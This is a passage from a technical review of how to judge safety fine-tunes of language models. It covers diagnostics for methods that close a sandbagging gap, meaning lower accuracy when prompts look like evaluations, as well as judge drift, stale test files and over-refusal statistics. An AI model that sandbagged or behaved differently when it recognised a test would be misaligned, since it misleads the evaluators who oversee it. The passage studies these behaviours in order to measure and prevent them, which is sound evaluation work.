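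The gap is r_D − r_E, where r_D is the share of correct answers when the prompt looks like ordinary deployment and r_E is the share when it looks like an evaluation. Δgap is the gap for a model trained with the protective method minus the gap for a model trained the same way without it. A negative Δgap means the method helped. The method must pass all four diagnostics.

| Diagnostic | Measurement | Condition for a pass |
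|---|---|---|
| (a) Reliability | Δgap on 48 held-out questions in 20 wordings each | Upper end of the 95% interval is below 0 |
| (b) Fresh subjects | Δgap on 300 questions from subjects not used in training | Δgap + 2SE < 0 with each of two standard errors |
| (c) Mechanism | ρ = \|α_A\| / \|α_T\|, computed from the change in the weights | ρ ≥ 0.6 if the method claims to shrink the whole update, ρ < 0.6 if it claims to target the unwanted behaviour |
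| (d) Transfer | Gap reduction Γ_P on the main task and Γ_X on a second task | Both are positive, and \|Γ_X − Γ_P\| ≤ 2√(SE_P² + SE_X²) |

Diagnostic (a) uses a bootstrap that resamples whole questions 5,000 times, because the 20 wordings of a question tend to get similar answers and so aren't independent. For one method, treating them as independent would have made the interval about half as wide.

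Diagnostic (b) checks that the gain isn't confined to the subjects used in training. The first standard error comes from comparing the two models question by question. It equals the standard deviation of δ divided by √300, where δ is the difference between the two models' gaps on one question. The second standard error treats the four accuracy rates as independent. A method that clears only one of the two limits is borderline and doesn't pass.

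Diagnostic (c) examines ΔW, the change that training made to the attention weights where the LoRA adapter sits. Two gradients computed on the original model give directions in weight space, v_T for answering the questions correctly and v_A for the behaviour that creates the gap. The quantity α_T = ⟨ΔW, v_T⟩/‖v_T‖ measures how far the update moved along the task direction, and α_A does the same for the unwanted behaviour. A method that only shrinks the whole update leaves the ratio α_A/α_T roughly unchanged, while one that specifically suppresses the unwanted behaviour lowers it.

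Diagnostic (d) repeats the training with the same settings on a different task, such as sycophancy. That task must have a gap for the training to close, so its baseline gap must be more than two standard errors above zero, and neither accuracy rate may be at the bottom or top of the scale.

The card records one of four verdicts. A *full-card pass* means the method strictly passed all four diagnostics, and a *near miss* means it passed some but failed or lacked at least one. *Missing evidence* means nobody ran a diagnostic, and *undefined* means a diagnostic couldn't apply because the baseline had no usable gap. The card must also report any lost accuracy, but this doesn't affect the verdict.

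### An audit with no full pass

Konrad and colleagues applied the standard to 46 cases, or "cells", and none received a full-card pass. A cell is typically one training method with one seed on one task. Most used Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, and several were baselines or reference runs with no protective method.

Most of the 46 cells lacked the data for at least one diagnostic, so this result doesn't amount to 46 failures. The paper reports 15 cells with data for diagnostic (a) in one place and 14 in another, perhaps because one bootstrap produced no usable interval. The other 31 or 32 could not have passed, however good the method was. Only one cell had results for all four diagnostics. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the audit as a survey of the available evidence.

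Among the methods that failed, AC-AdamW came closest to passing. It penalises changes to certain influential neurons during training. On the 48 original questions it reduced the gap by 15.6 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 27.3. On the 300 fresh questions it reduced the gap by only 5.2 points, from 31.2 to 26.0, when it needed a reduction of 7.4. It passed the mechanism check, but the transfer check was undefined because the baseline model for the second task got every question wrong under the evaluation wording.

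AC-AdamW also lowered accuracy in deployment by 11.9 points, from 52.9% to 41.0%. The gate did not cover this drop, but it matters because a gap can shrink when the model does worse in deployment as well as when it does better under evaluation. A model that guessed at random everywhere would have no gap. Of the 15.6 points by which the gap shrank, 11.9 came from lower accuracy in deployment and only 3.7 from higher accuracy under evaluation.

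Konrad and colleagues leave accuracy out of the verdict because the card is meant to support a claim about the gap, not to certify that a model is fit for use. They add that users can set their own minimum accuracy. This is reasonable for judging a research paper, since readers will tolerate different losses. A team choosing which model to run has to decide how much loss it accepts, and if the limit isn't in the gate, the team will decide after seeing the safety score. In the invented example, reporting over-refusal beside the verdict instead of counting it in the verdict would have turned a rejection into a pass.

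### SafeLoRA under the same standard

SafeLoRA, a published method for keeping a model safe during ordinary fine-tuning, was the only cell with all four results. It uses the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training to estimate the direction of safe behaviour. When a LoRA update differs too much from that direction, SafeLoRA projects the update back onto it. Konrad and colleagues ran the released code on their sandbagging task.

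| Diagnostic | SafeLoRA's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Reliability | Gap down 5.0 points, interval from 16.0 down to 6.3 up | Fail |
| (b) Fresh subjects | Gap down 2.7 points, with 4.1 needed | Fail |
| (c) Mechanism | ρ = 0.89 | Fail if it claims to target the unwanted behaviour, pass if it claims to shrink the update |
| (d) Transfer | Gap down 30.0 points on the second task and 2.7 on the first | Fail |

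The first two failures are straightforward, but the third depends on a label that Konrad and colleagues assigned to SafeLoRA themselves, and they report the result under both labels. Training with no protective method also has a ρ of 0.89, so almost any method can pass this check by claiming only to shrink the update.

SafeLoRA failed the transfer diagnostic because it helped far more on the second task than on the first, and the rule allows a difference of only 6.5 points in either direction. A large unexplained difference is a reason to look closer, but the diagnostic is meant to catch gains that don't carry over. A one-sided rule, requiring only that the second gain not be much smaller than the first, would have caught such gains and let SafeLoRA pass.

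Konrad and colleagues limit their conclusion to the installed gap on one family of models, and state that they aren't judging SafeLoRA's effectiveness in general. This limit is important because SafeLoRA was designed to preserve safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than to remove sandbagging.

### Whether a standard that nothing passes is useful

Mo and colleagues' stopping rules all failed, but a rival method, DEER, passed the same gates. Konrad and colleagues have no example of a method that passed theirs. They argue that the bar should be higher because a full-card pass supports a stronger claim than an improvement on one held-out set. They also argue that passing is possible in principle. They describe a kind of update that would pass the mechanism check and could also close the gap on both tasks, and they show that their software returns a pass for a card filled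 in with four good results.

The software check shows that the code works, but not that any real training method can pass. A better control would be a model trained on the same questions without the examples that create the gap. If even that model failed the first two diagnostics, the tests would be at fault.

The tests are also small, so the lack of a full pass is weak evidence that the methods don't work. The interval for AC-AdamW implies a standard error of about 5.8 points on diagnostic (a) and 3.7 on diagnostic (b). With errors of that size, a method that truly removed 10 points of the gap would pass (a) about 41% of the time and (b) about 76% of the time. If the two results are independent, it would pass both only 31% of the time, even before any checks on mechanism or transfer.

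The separate diagnostics are more informative than the combined verdict. Reductions of 5 to 10 points on the original 48 questions were often small or borderline on the 300 fresh ones, while the baseline barely changed. With another method, the gap fell to zero on the training questions but was still 37.7 points on held-out questions.

A team deciding whether to keep a fine-tune can borrow the requirement for fresh subjects and test it with more prompts. The gate doesn't need the mechanism check, because the team can use a fine-tune without knowing how it works. It needs a transfer test only if the team expects the new behaviour to hold on untested tasks. Each condition the team omits leaves more resources for good tests of harm and usefulness.

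### When a damaged model gets a safety score

Even a gate that tests usefulness separately can give the wrong result if a loss of ability distorts the safety score. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found such distortion when they fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. Two of the tasks, ARC and BoolQ, require single-letter or single-word answers, and some models began to answer everything that way. A Llama model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled that answer unsafe.

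Llama Guard labelled many incoherent answers harmful, so a model that could no longer hold a conversation looked dangerous. One Qwen model scored 27.0% harmful before training on ARC and 48.7% after. The version trained with SafeLoRA scored 4.5%. Part of that difference probably comes from SafeLoRA keeping the answers coherent, so the scores alone would exaggerate how much harmful behaviour it prevented.

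Vishnubhotla and colleagues think a judge should call nonsensical answers safe, since a stray letter can't help anyone commit a crime. This avoids wrongly marking those answers unsafe, but it also gives a broken candidate an excellent safety score. The team running the fine-tune therefore has to measure ability under either kind of judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model. High perplexity is often a sign that the answers no longer make sense.

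They also recommend tying each comparison to a goal the fine-tune is meant to achieve, such as accuracy on school mathematics. Otherwise a researcher can choose the training settings arbitrarily, and two methods may look different only because one model has learned less. The table shows how much the choice of version matters. Each entry gives accuracy on the task, then the share of harmful answers.

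| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, safest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Qwen-4B, school mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen-8B, science questions | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

For Llama-8B, choosing the safest version instead of the most accurate one lowers harmful answers by 0.7 points and accuracy by 18 points. A team that measured only safety would choose the safest version without noticing the lost accuracy. SafeLoRA improved both measures for Qwen-4B and worsened both for Qwen-8B, so a team can't assume it will help a new model. Because Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose each version by one of the scores shown, the winner's curse makes some of these figures look better than they should.

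The safety condition also has to specify a benchmark. After training on mathematics, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. It would pass a gate that accepted improvement on either benchmark but fail one that required improvement on both. The result can also depend on whether the judge measures harmful answers or compliance with harmful requests. For the smallest Llama model, harmful answers sometimes fell during training while compliance rose.

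### Testing before and after the safeguards

A candidate can pass a gate that compares it only with the incumbent and still be too dangerous to use. A drop from 12% to 7% compliance with harmful requests might be good enough for a model that knows little about weapons, but 7% would be far too high for one that could give expert help. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore argue that companies should test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing a version that refuses nothing shows what harm the model could help with, and testing the version with safeguards shows how often it actually helps.

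| | Safeguarded model refuses dangerous requests | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Model lacks dangerous abilities | Little risk, probably even with public weights | Perhaps safe now, but safeguards must improve before a more capable model arrives |
| Model has dangerous abilities | Perhaps safe behind a company's own service, if the weights are secure | Unsafe to release without stronger safeguards |

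Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four models that were current in early 2025. On multiple-choice chemistry questions chosen to indicate dangerous knowledge, o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous chemistry requests, and the others with 10–15%. If 60% is the highest acceptable level of knowledge, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before release, but o1 could be safe behind a restricted service. If the limit is 80%, all four might be suitable for release. With only 39 requests, GPT-4o's compliance rate is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the multiple-choice scores instead. They present the results as an illustration, not as a safety assessment.

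The incumbent in a keep-or-reject decision has usually had safety training of its own, so comparing it with the candidate shows only what the latest fine-tune added. To learn what an attacker could get by breaking all the safeguards, the team needs a version trained to refuse nothing. If that version is dangerous, the gate should include an absolute ceiling on the candidate's compliance with the worst kinds of request. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a model complies with fewer than 1% of weapons requests, a team needs about 300 such prompts with no failures.

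Bowen and colleagues found that few companies had published results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1, while Anthropic reported on versions that rarely refused and Google on versions with safeguards. Meta's one-sentence summary for Llama 3.1 didn't make clear which version it had tested. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI would have required companies to compare risk with and without safeguards.

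Bowen and colleagues argue that testing a model's refusals is useful for planning even when the model can't help with a chemical weapon, because a company can learn that its refusal training is weak while the model is too limited for that to do harm. This is their reply to the objection that one convincing argument for safety should be enough. They also think strict access controls can manage the risk of creating a version without refusals, which some may object is itself dangerous and worth stealing. This second objection has little force for a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can fine-tune the refusals away.

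## Whether a frozen evaluation file stays a fair test

A gate compares the candidate's score with the incumbent's, so both scores have to come from the same test. Teams usually try to ensure this by freezing the prompts and recording a hash of the file. But a score also depends on how the team presents the prompts, how it generates the answers and which grader labels them, and the hash can't detect changes to any of these.

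Suppose the team in the invented example tested the incumbent in spring and stored the result, 48 failures in 400. In autumn the team runs the candidate on the same file, and the hash matches. If the company that hosts the judge updated the judge between the two runs, the scores come from different tests, and nothing in the file shows the change.

### What a team has to freeze

| Item | What to record | How it can change unnoticed |
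|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Exact text, including capitals and spacing | Someone tidies the formatting |
| Splits | Which items are for training, choosing and final testing | One prompt sits in two splits |
| Chat template | The markers and standing instructions around each prompt | A software update adds a marker |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, seeds, length limit, batch size, software versions | A new server groups the prompts differently |
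| Number of samples | Answers per prompt, and how to combine their labels | A rushed run collects one answer instead of five |
| Judge version | Hash of the weights, or the dated name of a hosted model | The host updates the model |
| Judge prompt | Full instructions and settings | Someone clarifies a definition |
| Scoring code | The code that turns labels into a score, with a rule for missing labels | A blank label counts as safe |

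Some changes to the format of test prompts can reverse a comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, for training small models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Changing only the spaces and quotation marks in the test prompts barely affected the comparison, but putting the prompts in capitals moved LoRA from 2.8 points behind full fine-tuning to 2.9 points ahead on one of the two architectures.

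The chat template, which marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, is easy to get wrong because people rarely look at it. In the same study, the early scores for a larger reference model came from prompts with two start markers instead of one. The later score, from prompts with a single marker, differed from the early one by more than the half point the researchers had allowed.

Larsen's repeated runs showed that setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Llama 3.1 8B returned five identical answers for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The way the hardware groups prompts into batches probably contributes. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, reports over-refusal rates of 4% to 6% in its unmodified models across two ways of batching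 the prompts. A difference of that size is too large to ignore when a gate's margin is three points.

The number of samples matters because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. If a model complies with a harmful prompt 20% of the time, a test that collects one answer will record a failure 20% of the time. With five answers, a rule that counts any harmful answer as a failure will record one 67% of the time, and a majority rule 6% of the time. The any-answer rule better reflects what a persistent user could get, while the majority rule gives a steadier picture of the model's usual behaviour. Either can be sensible, but the team has to use the same one for the incumbent and the candidate.

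Larsen also measured how many answers it takes to get a stable label. At temperature 0, one answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label over five answers 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, one answer matched 90.3% of the time, and using three answers raised this only to 94.8%. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the answers being checked were among the five that set the majority.

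### Different labels for the same answers

Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts both by searching the start of each answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" and by using the judge Llama Guard 3. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, or 10.6%. In 8,917 of those cases, the search found no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated the answer safe. In the other 736, the search found a refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated the answer unsafe.

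One answer repeated a request for a program to steal company data and added that this was "highly illegal and unethical". The answer gives a criminal nothing useful, but a team that counts refusals would count it as a failure. Counting refusals and checking for harmful help measure different things, so neither is necessarily wrong. But if the protocol only says that the team will measure "safety", the team can choose the method later.

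Using the same method for both models doesn't always remove the problem. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful data, 7% of the answers were neither a recognised refusal nor unsafe. Freezing some of the layers during the same training raised the share to 30%. Training had changed the style of the answers, which changed how often the two methods disagreed.

Let *s* be the share of harmful answers that a judge correctly flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is *p* has a measured rate of *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the measured difference is (*s* − *f*) times the true difference. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, a true fall of 5 points is measured as 4.25, so the errors only shrink the gain. But if the candidate and the incumbent both have a true rate of 12%, and the candidate's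 writing style lowers *f* to 0.02, the candidate's measured rate will be 2.6 points lower even though it is no safer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples, warns that a model can seem robust only because judges miss harm in its style of answer. It also found that some popular attacks succeed largely through the judge's false alarms. An attack that tries many versions of a request gives the judge many chances to make a mistake, and so does the any-answer rule. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five harmless answers 23% of the time. Before relying on a judge, a team should have people label a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

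Agreement between judges can't replace those human labels, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measures how consistent judges are with themselves and each other when no correct label is available. These measurements can expose an unreliable judge.

The largest risk comes from using different judges to score the incumbent and the candidate. Larsen had Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. If partial answers count as failures, the failure rate is 13.0% with Llama 70B's labels and 19.6% with Haiku's. A team that scored the incumbent with Haiku and an identical candidate with Llama 70B would see an improvement of 6.6 points, which is larger than the entire 5-point gain in the invented example.

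Even a single judge can give identical text different labels. Larsen looked at prompts to which a model had given the same answer five times at temperature zero. The judge, Haiku, gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. A team can lower the judge's temperature, or store one label for each distinct prompt-answer pair and reuse it.

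The frozen file needs to include the judge's instructions word for word, because Zhang found that rewording them can change the score. Small details in the scoring code can matter just as much. In one evaluation, Lee and colleagues converted different kinds of apostrophe to a standard form before searching for refusals, since a search for "can't" typed with one kind may miss the other.

### When a hosted judge changes

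A team can't safely allow for judge updates by assuming that newer models are stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a set of specially chosen proposals, but on a wider set the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

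The third model, Mistral-Small, stopped being useful for the task because its new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote different comments about each one. If a pipeline had used it to pick the best 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection would have changed. Only 14 percentage points of that turnover came from the version change, and the rest was noise that also appeared between two runs of the same version. The new version could still tell good work from bad in code review, so a judge that passes a check on one kind of material may fail on another.

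A team's judge model may also change or become unavailable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve hosted models grade student essays. All five version changes in the study shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Partway through the study, the provider restricted one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, as a legacy model, so it graded the Portuguese essays but could not grade the English ones. Several of the other model names were aliases, which a provider can redirect to a new version without changing the name.

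Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reached a similar conclusion on four other sets of judgments. Only one upgrade between neighbouring models clearly improved accuracy, the one from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size. Neither study tested safety judges. They could be steadier, but a team has no reason to assume so when it can easily check.

The usual check is to rescore a set of anchor items on a schedule. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100. Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 judge calls. Under their proposal, the team stops using the judge if it now gives most items the same score, rescores everything if the ranking of the items has changed, and adjusts the scores if only their general level has moved.

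Adjusting the level makes less sense for safety labels, which are often just "safe" or "unsafe". It could correct an average rate but wouldn't show which answers had changed label, which a paired test requires. In the invented example, rescoring both models takes only 1,600 judge calls, so the team should rescore them whenever the judge might have changed. Better still, it can download a judge with public weights and hash them. Such a judge may be less accurate than the best hosted one, but the team can run it again a year later.

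Rescoring can leave gaps. *Who Drifted* (2026), on distinguishing a change in the judge from a change in the system it scores, simulates a silent policy change by instructing the same judge to be stricter. In one dataset, a content filter blocked the rescoring of 3 of 1,498 items, so the researchers kept those items' old scores. That hardly matters for general chat data, but half of a safety file consists of harmful requests, so a filter would probably block many more, and the blocked answers might well be the worst ones.

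### Faults that leave no trace

The software behind *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* blocks certain faulty configurations. Each was a mistake or near miss in the researchers' pilots, and the run would have finished and produced plausible numbers. Two involved the data. The released test set shared prompts with the training set, and one split consisted of two files, so a program could read the first and silently miss the second. Another configuration assigned the two methods being compared to different machines, which would have mixed any effect of the hardware with the effect of the method.

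The software also stops if any name in the list of layers to train matches nothing in the model, because the standard adapter library raises an error only when every name is wrong. Similarly, if the adapter doesn't load at test time, a safety team compares the incumbent with itself, and the few discordant pairs are noise. It's therefore worth checking that the candidate's output differs from the incumbent's on a prompt where it should.

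Of the 1,964 test rows, 219 had a prompt that also appeared in the training data, and for 34 of these the two copies had different labels. The researchers removed the repeated rows before scoring. About a third of the prompts in a separate forum collection, meant as an outside test, also appeared in the training data.

In the invented example, the same rate of overlap would affect about 45 of the 400 harmful prompts. If the overlap were random, the incumbent would fail about five of these, so a candidate that had memorised refusals for all 45 would gain at most 1.3 points. But overlap is seldom random. A team that writes training examples from the incumbent's failures may copy in the prompts where a gain is possible, and memorising those could account for the entire five-point gain.

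Exact matching misses near-copies. When Larsen merged two benchmarks, he also dropped prompts whose text was at least 90% similar to one he had already kept. A safety team can compare its training and test files the same way, though this will still miss a thorough paraphrase.

### How a file goes stale

Freezing an evaluation file doesn't stop the models and judges used with it from changing. Once someone publishes the prompts, later versions of either may train on them. When Zhang and Yang asked judges to identify the proposals they were scoring, the old Qwen version could name 12% and the new one 29%. This shows only that the model had encountered the work or could reconstruct its title, not that the text was in its training data. But the longer a public file stays in use, the harder it is to rule out that a model trained on it.

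Checking for memorisation is hard when prompts are short. Sunkavalli gave each judge the first 150 words of an essay, compared the judge's continuation with the real text, and found no sign of memorisation. Half of the safety prompts in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* are about 16 tokens or shorter, so there is no long passage for a model to continue.

A frozen file becomes a less fair test with repeated use, even if nobody leaks it. A model can also recognise that it is being tested when it has never seen the test before, which OpenAI lists as a limit on its results for GPT-6 Astra. If the safety training data resemble the frozen file, the candidate may learn to refuse requests written in that style but still answer the same requests in ordinary conversation. The incumbent hasn't had this training, so the comparison is unfair even when both models get identical prompts. Adding requests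 adapted from real conversations would help show whether the candidate refuses only test-style requests.

### Errors frozen in place

An evaluation file can also be flawed from the start. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair problems. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

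In June the research organisation Epoch AI updated its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, to address errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier launched with 50 problems and has 43 in the new version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so scores from before and after the correction aren't directly comparable.

Both benchmarks test ability, not safety, and experts can eventually agree on a correct answer for most of their problems. Errors in a safety file are harder to settle. The prompts in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* come from Aegis 2.0, a public collection in which annotators agreed on 74% of the labels. When two copies of a prompt have different labels, one label may be a mistake, or the prompt may be ambiguous.

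OpenAI examined problems that models failed, which was an efficient way to find tests that reject good solutions but was unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones. In a keep-or-reject decision, checking only failures would bias the result. Suppose the team rereads only the 10 harmful prompts that the candidate broke, decides that the judge was wrong about 3, and removes those losses. The measured gain rises from 5 points to 5.75. If the judge was wrong equally often about the 30 prompts that the candidate fixed, 9 of those wins were false too, and the corrected gain is only 3.5 points. The team has to check both the prompts that the candidate broke and those it fixed, ideally without knowing which model gave which answer.

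### Replacing and repairing the test

An outside organisation can keep the prompts secret, which keeps them out of the training data and prevents the team from tuning a candidate to them. This is fairly easy for an adapter on a public model, because the team can send the adapter and let the organisation run the whole test. With a closed model, the prompts usually pass through the developer's servers and may end up in its logs, so the organisation has to trust the developer not to use them.

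Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Most FrontierMath problems are unpublished, so few outsiders could have spotted the mistakes. Anyone who holds a secret safety set should have independent people check its prompts before first use, and should test the judge on answers from a model that is not part of the decision.

Another remedy is to freeze the recipe for producing prompts and use it to make new ones for each candidate. The recipe would fix the sources, the share of each type of harm, the instructions to the writers and the rules for rejecting a prompt. If a language model writes the prompts, the team has to freeze that model as well. New prompts guard against memorisation and overuse of the same file, but they repeat any mistake in the recipe, and a candidate can still learn the recipe's style.

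New prompts also require retesting the incumbent. An unchanged model with a 12% failure rate would typically get scores that differ by 2.3 points on two random draws of 400 prompts (one standard error of the difference). Comparing the candidate's score on new prompts with the incumbent's score on old ones would add this noise to the decision for no benefit.

A team that can't get new prompts for every evaluation can keep one frozen file for development and a sealed one for the final decision. It opens the sealed file once, after choosing a candidate, and then treats those prompts as development data. This is the best option for important decisions such as releases. It would use up prompts too quickly for small weekly updates, where larger reusable tests that return only "pass" or "fail" are more practical.

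Whichever test the team uses, someone may find an error after the results are in. The team should apply the correction to every affected item for both models and report the verdict before and after, subject to any approval the protocol requires. It can rescore saved answers if only the labels were wrong, but both models have to answer again if the prompt or the chat template was wrong. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that one part of its formatting test hadn't varied what the plan said it would. The researchers had saved no trained weights, so they would have had to retrain the models to repeat that part, and they decided not to. A team can avoid having to retrain by keeping the incumbent, the candidate and all their answers for as long as anyone might question the decision.

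## Whether stricter acceptance rules lead to better models

A stricter acceptance rule might make a team's reported gains more accurate. It might also produce a better model after a long series of decisions, but more accurate reports don't guarantee that. For example, a team that rejected every candidate would report no false gains, but its model wouldn't improve.

Suppose a team accepts every candidate that scores better than the current model, but all the candidates are exactly as good as the first model. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates how many the team would still accept. If the measurement errors are independent, the i-th version tested has a 1/i chance of having the best score so far. Adding these chances gives an average of 2.9 acceptances in 25 candidates and 6.5 in 1,000.

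All of those gains would be false, but the model would be no worse than before. A strict rule would have corrected the report without changing the model's quality. Strict rules therefore protect the model when they reject harmful candidates, but hold it back when they reject small improvements.

### How much of a measured gain is real

Hu and Tang studied systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round the model writes several new versions, and the system keeps the best one if it outscores the current version on a small selection set.

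In their statistical model, each candidate's measured gain is the sum of its true effect, an error that all candidates in the round share, and an error of its own. The shared error comes from comparing every candidate with the same incumbent on the same items. If s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e that of the candidates' own errors, then on average a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real.

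This share is the *shrinkage factor*. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the factor is 1/5, so a winner that measures 5 points ahead of the average candidate is probably about 1 point ahead. With 16 selection items, Hu and Tang found that 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the task and model.

The same model gives the best threshold for a single decision on fresh data. If all the errors are independent and the average candidate changes performance by μ, the team should accept a measured gain only if it exceeds −μe²/s². Suppose e is 1.6 points. If the average candidate makes the model 1 point worse, the threshold is about 2.6 points when s is 1 point. It falls to about 0.6 when s is 2 points, because a high score is then more likely to reflect a real difference. If the average candidate is neutral,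 the threshold is zero, and the team should keep whichever model scores higher. An ordinary 5% significance test would set the threshold at about 2.6 points in all three cases, which is right for the first and too strict for the other two.

### What happened over whole runs

Hu and Tang then registered a study of complete runs. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on TREC only. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction and lasted 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The system reused the same 16, 64 or 256 selection items throughout a run, and Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 other items. They ran every combination with eight seeds.

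| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Real gains are larger with 256 selection items than with 16 | Supported on TREC (10.5 points larger for the small model, 6.4 for the large one) but not on GSM8K (1.6 points, p = 0.48) |
| The final score overstates real accuracy by less with 256 items than with 16 | 10.5 to 15.9 points less, significant in three of four settings |
| Keeping the better score with 16 items makes the model worse on Banking77 | Not supported: 0.6 points worse, with a standard error of 0.7 |
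| A threshold calibrated on a pilot run beats keeping the better score | Not supported: 2.1 points worse (p = 0.06) |
| Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half beats keeping the better score | Not supported: 1.6 points worse (p = 0.19) |

When the system simply kept the better score, its final score was 13 to 20 points above real accuracy with 16 items and 1 to 5 points above with 256.

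The study also included McNemar's test, which accepts a candidate only if it wins significantly more of the discordant items than it loses. The next table averages the results over the four settings, with 32 runs in each row. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Rule | Selection items | Changes kept in 32 runs | Real gain | Final score minus real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the better score | 16 | 69 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
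| Calibrated threshold | 16 | 50 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Choose, then confirm | 16 | 31 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| McNemar's test | 16 | 3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Keep the better score | 64 | 111 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Calibrated threshold | 64 | 82 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Choose, then confirm | 64 | 60 | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| McNemar's test | 64 | 28 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Keep the better score | 256 | 150 | 11.8 | 2.6 |

With 16 items, McNemar's test made the final scores much more accurate, mainly because it kept only three changes in 32 runs. A candidate needs at least five wins and no losses to pass, and few do so on 16 items. As a result, the runs missed most of the available improvement. The simplest rule with the largest selection set did best on both measures, though it used sixteen times as many evaluations as the same rule with 16 items.

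Strict rules may do better when there is little to gain. On GSM8K with 64 items, runs that used McNemar's test gained 2.7 points, while runs that kept whichever version scored higher lost 1.1. But both figures are uncertain by more than a point, and this comparison wasn't one of the five hypotheses.

The calibrated threshold did worst on GSM8K, where Hu and Tang had calibrated it on a single pilot run. It was 5.7 points below the simple rule there. When the four settings are pooled, its 95% interval runs from 4.3 points worse than the simple rule to 0.1 points better, which almost rules out a useful benefit in runs like these.

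The simple rule may have held up because reusing the selection set makes it stricter over time. If the incumbent was accepted partly through luck on 16 items, later candidates have to beat its inflated score on the same items. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. Consistent with lock-in, the measured gains from changes accepted later in a run with 16 items were too high by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 points implied by the model for fresh items. The study didn't isolate the cause, and lock-in could also make a system reject real improvements.

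### Gains that appear only in the optimiser's score

A team fine-tuning a model for safety usually starts from a reasonably good incumbent, not from a one-sentence instruction. Hu and Tang therefore also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction. In the four planned runs per task, the average reported gains with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

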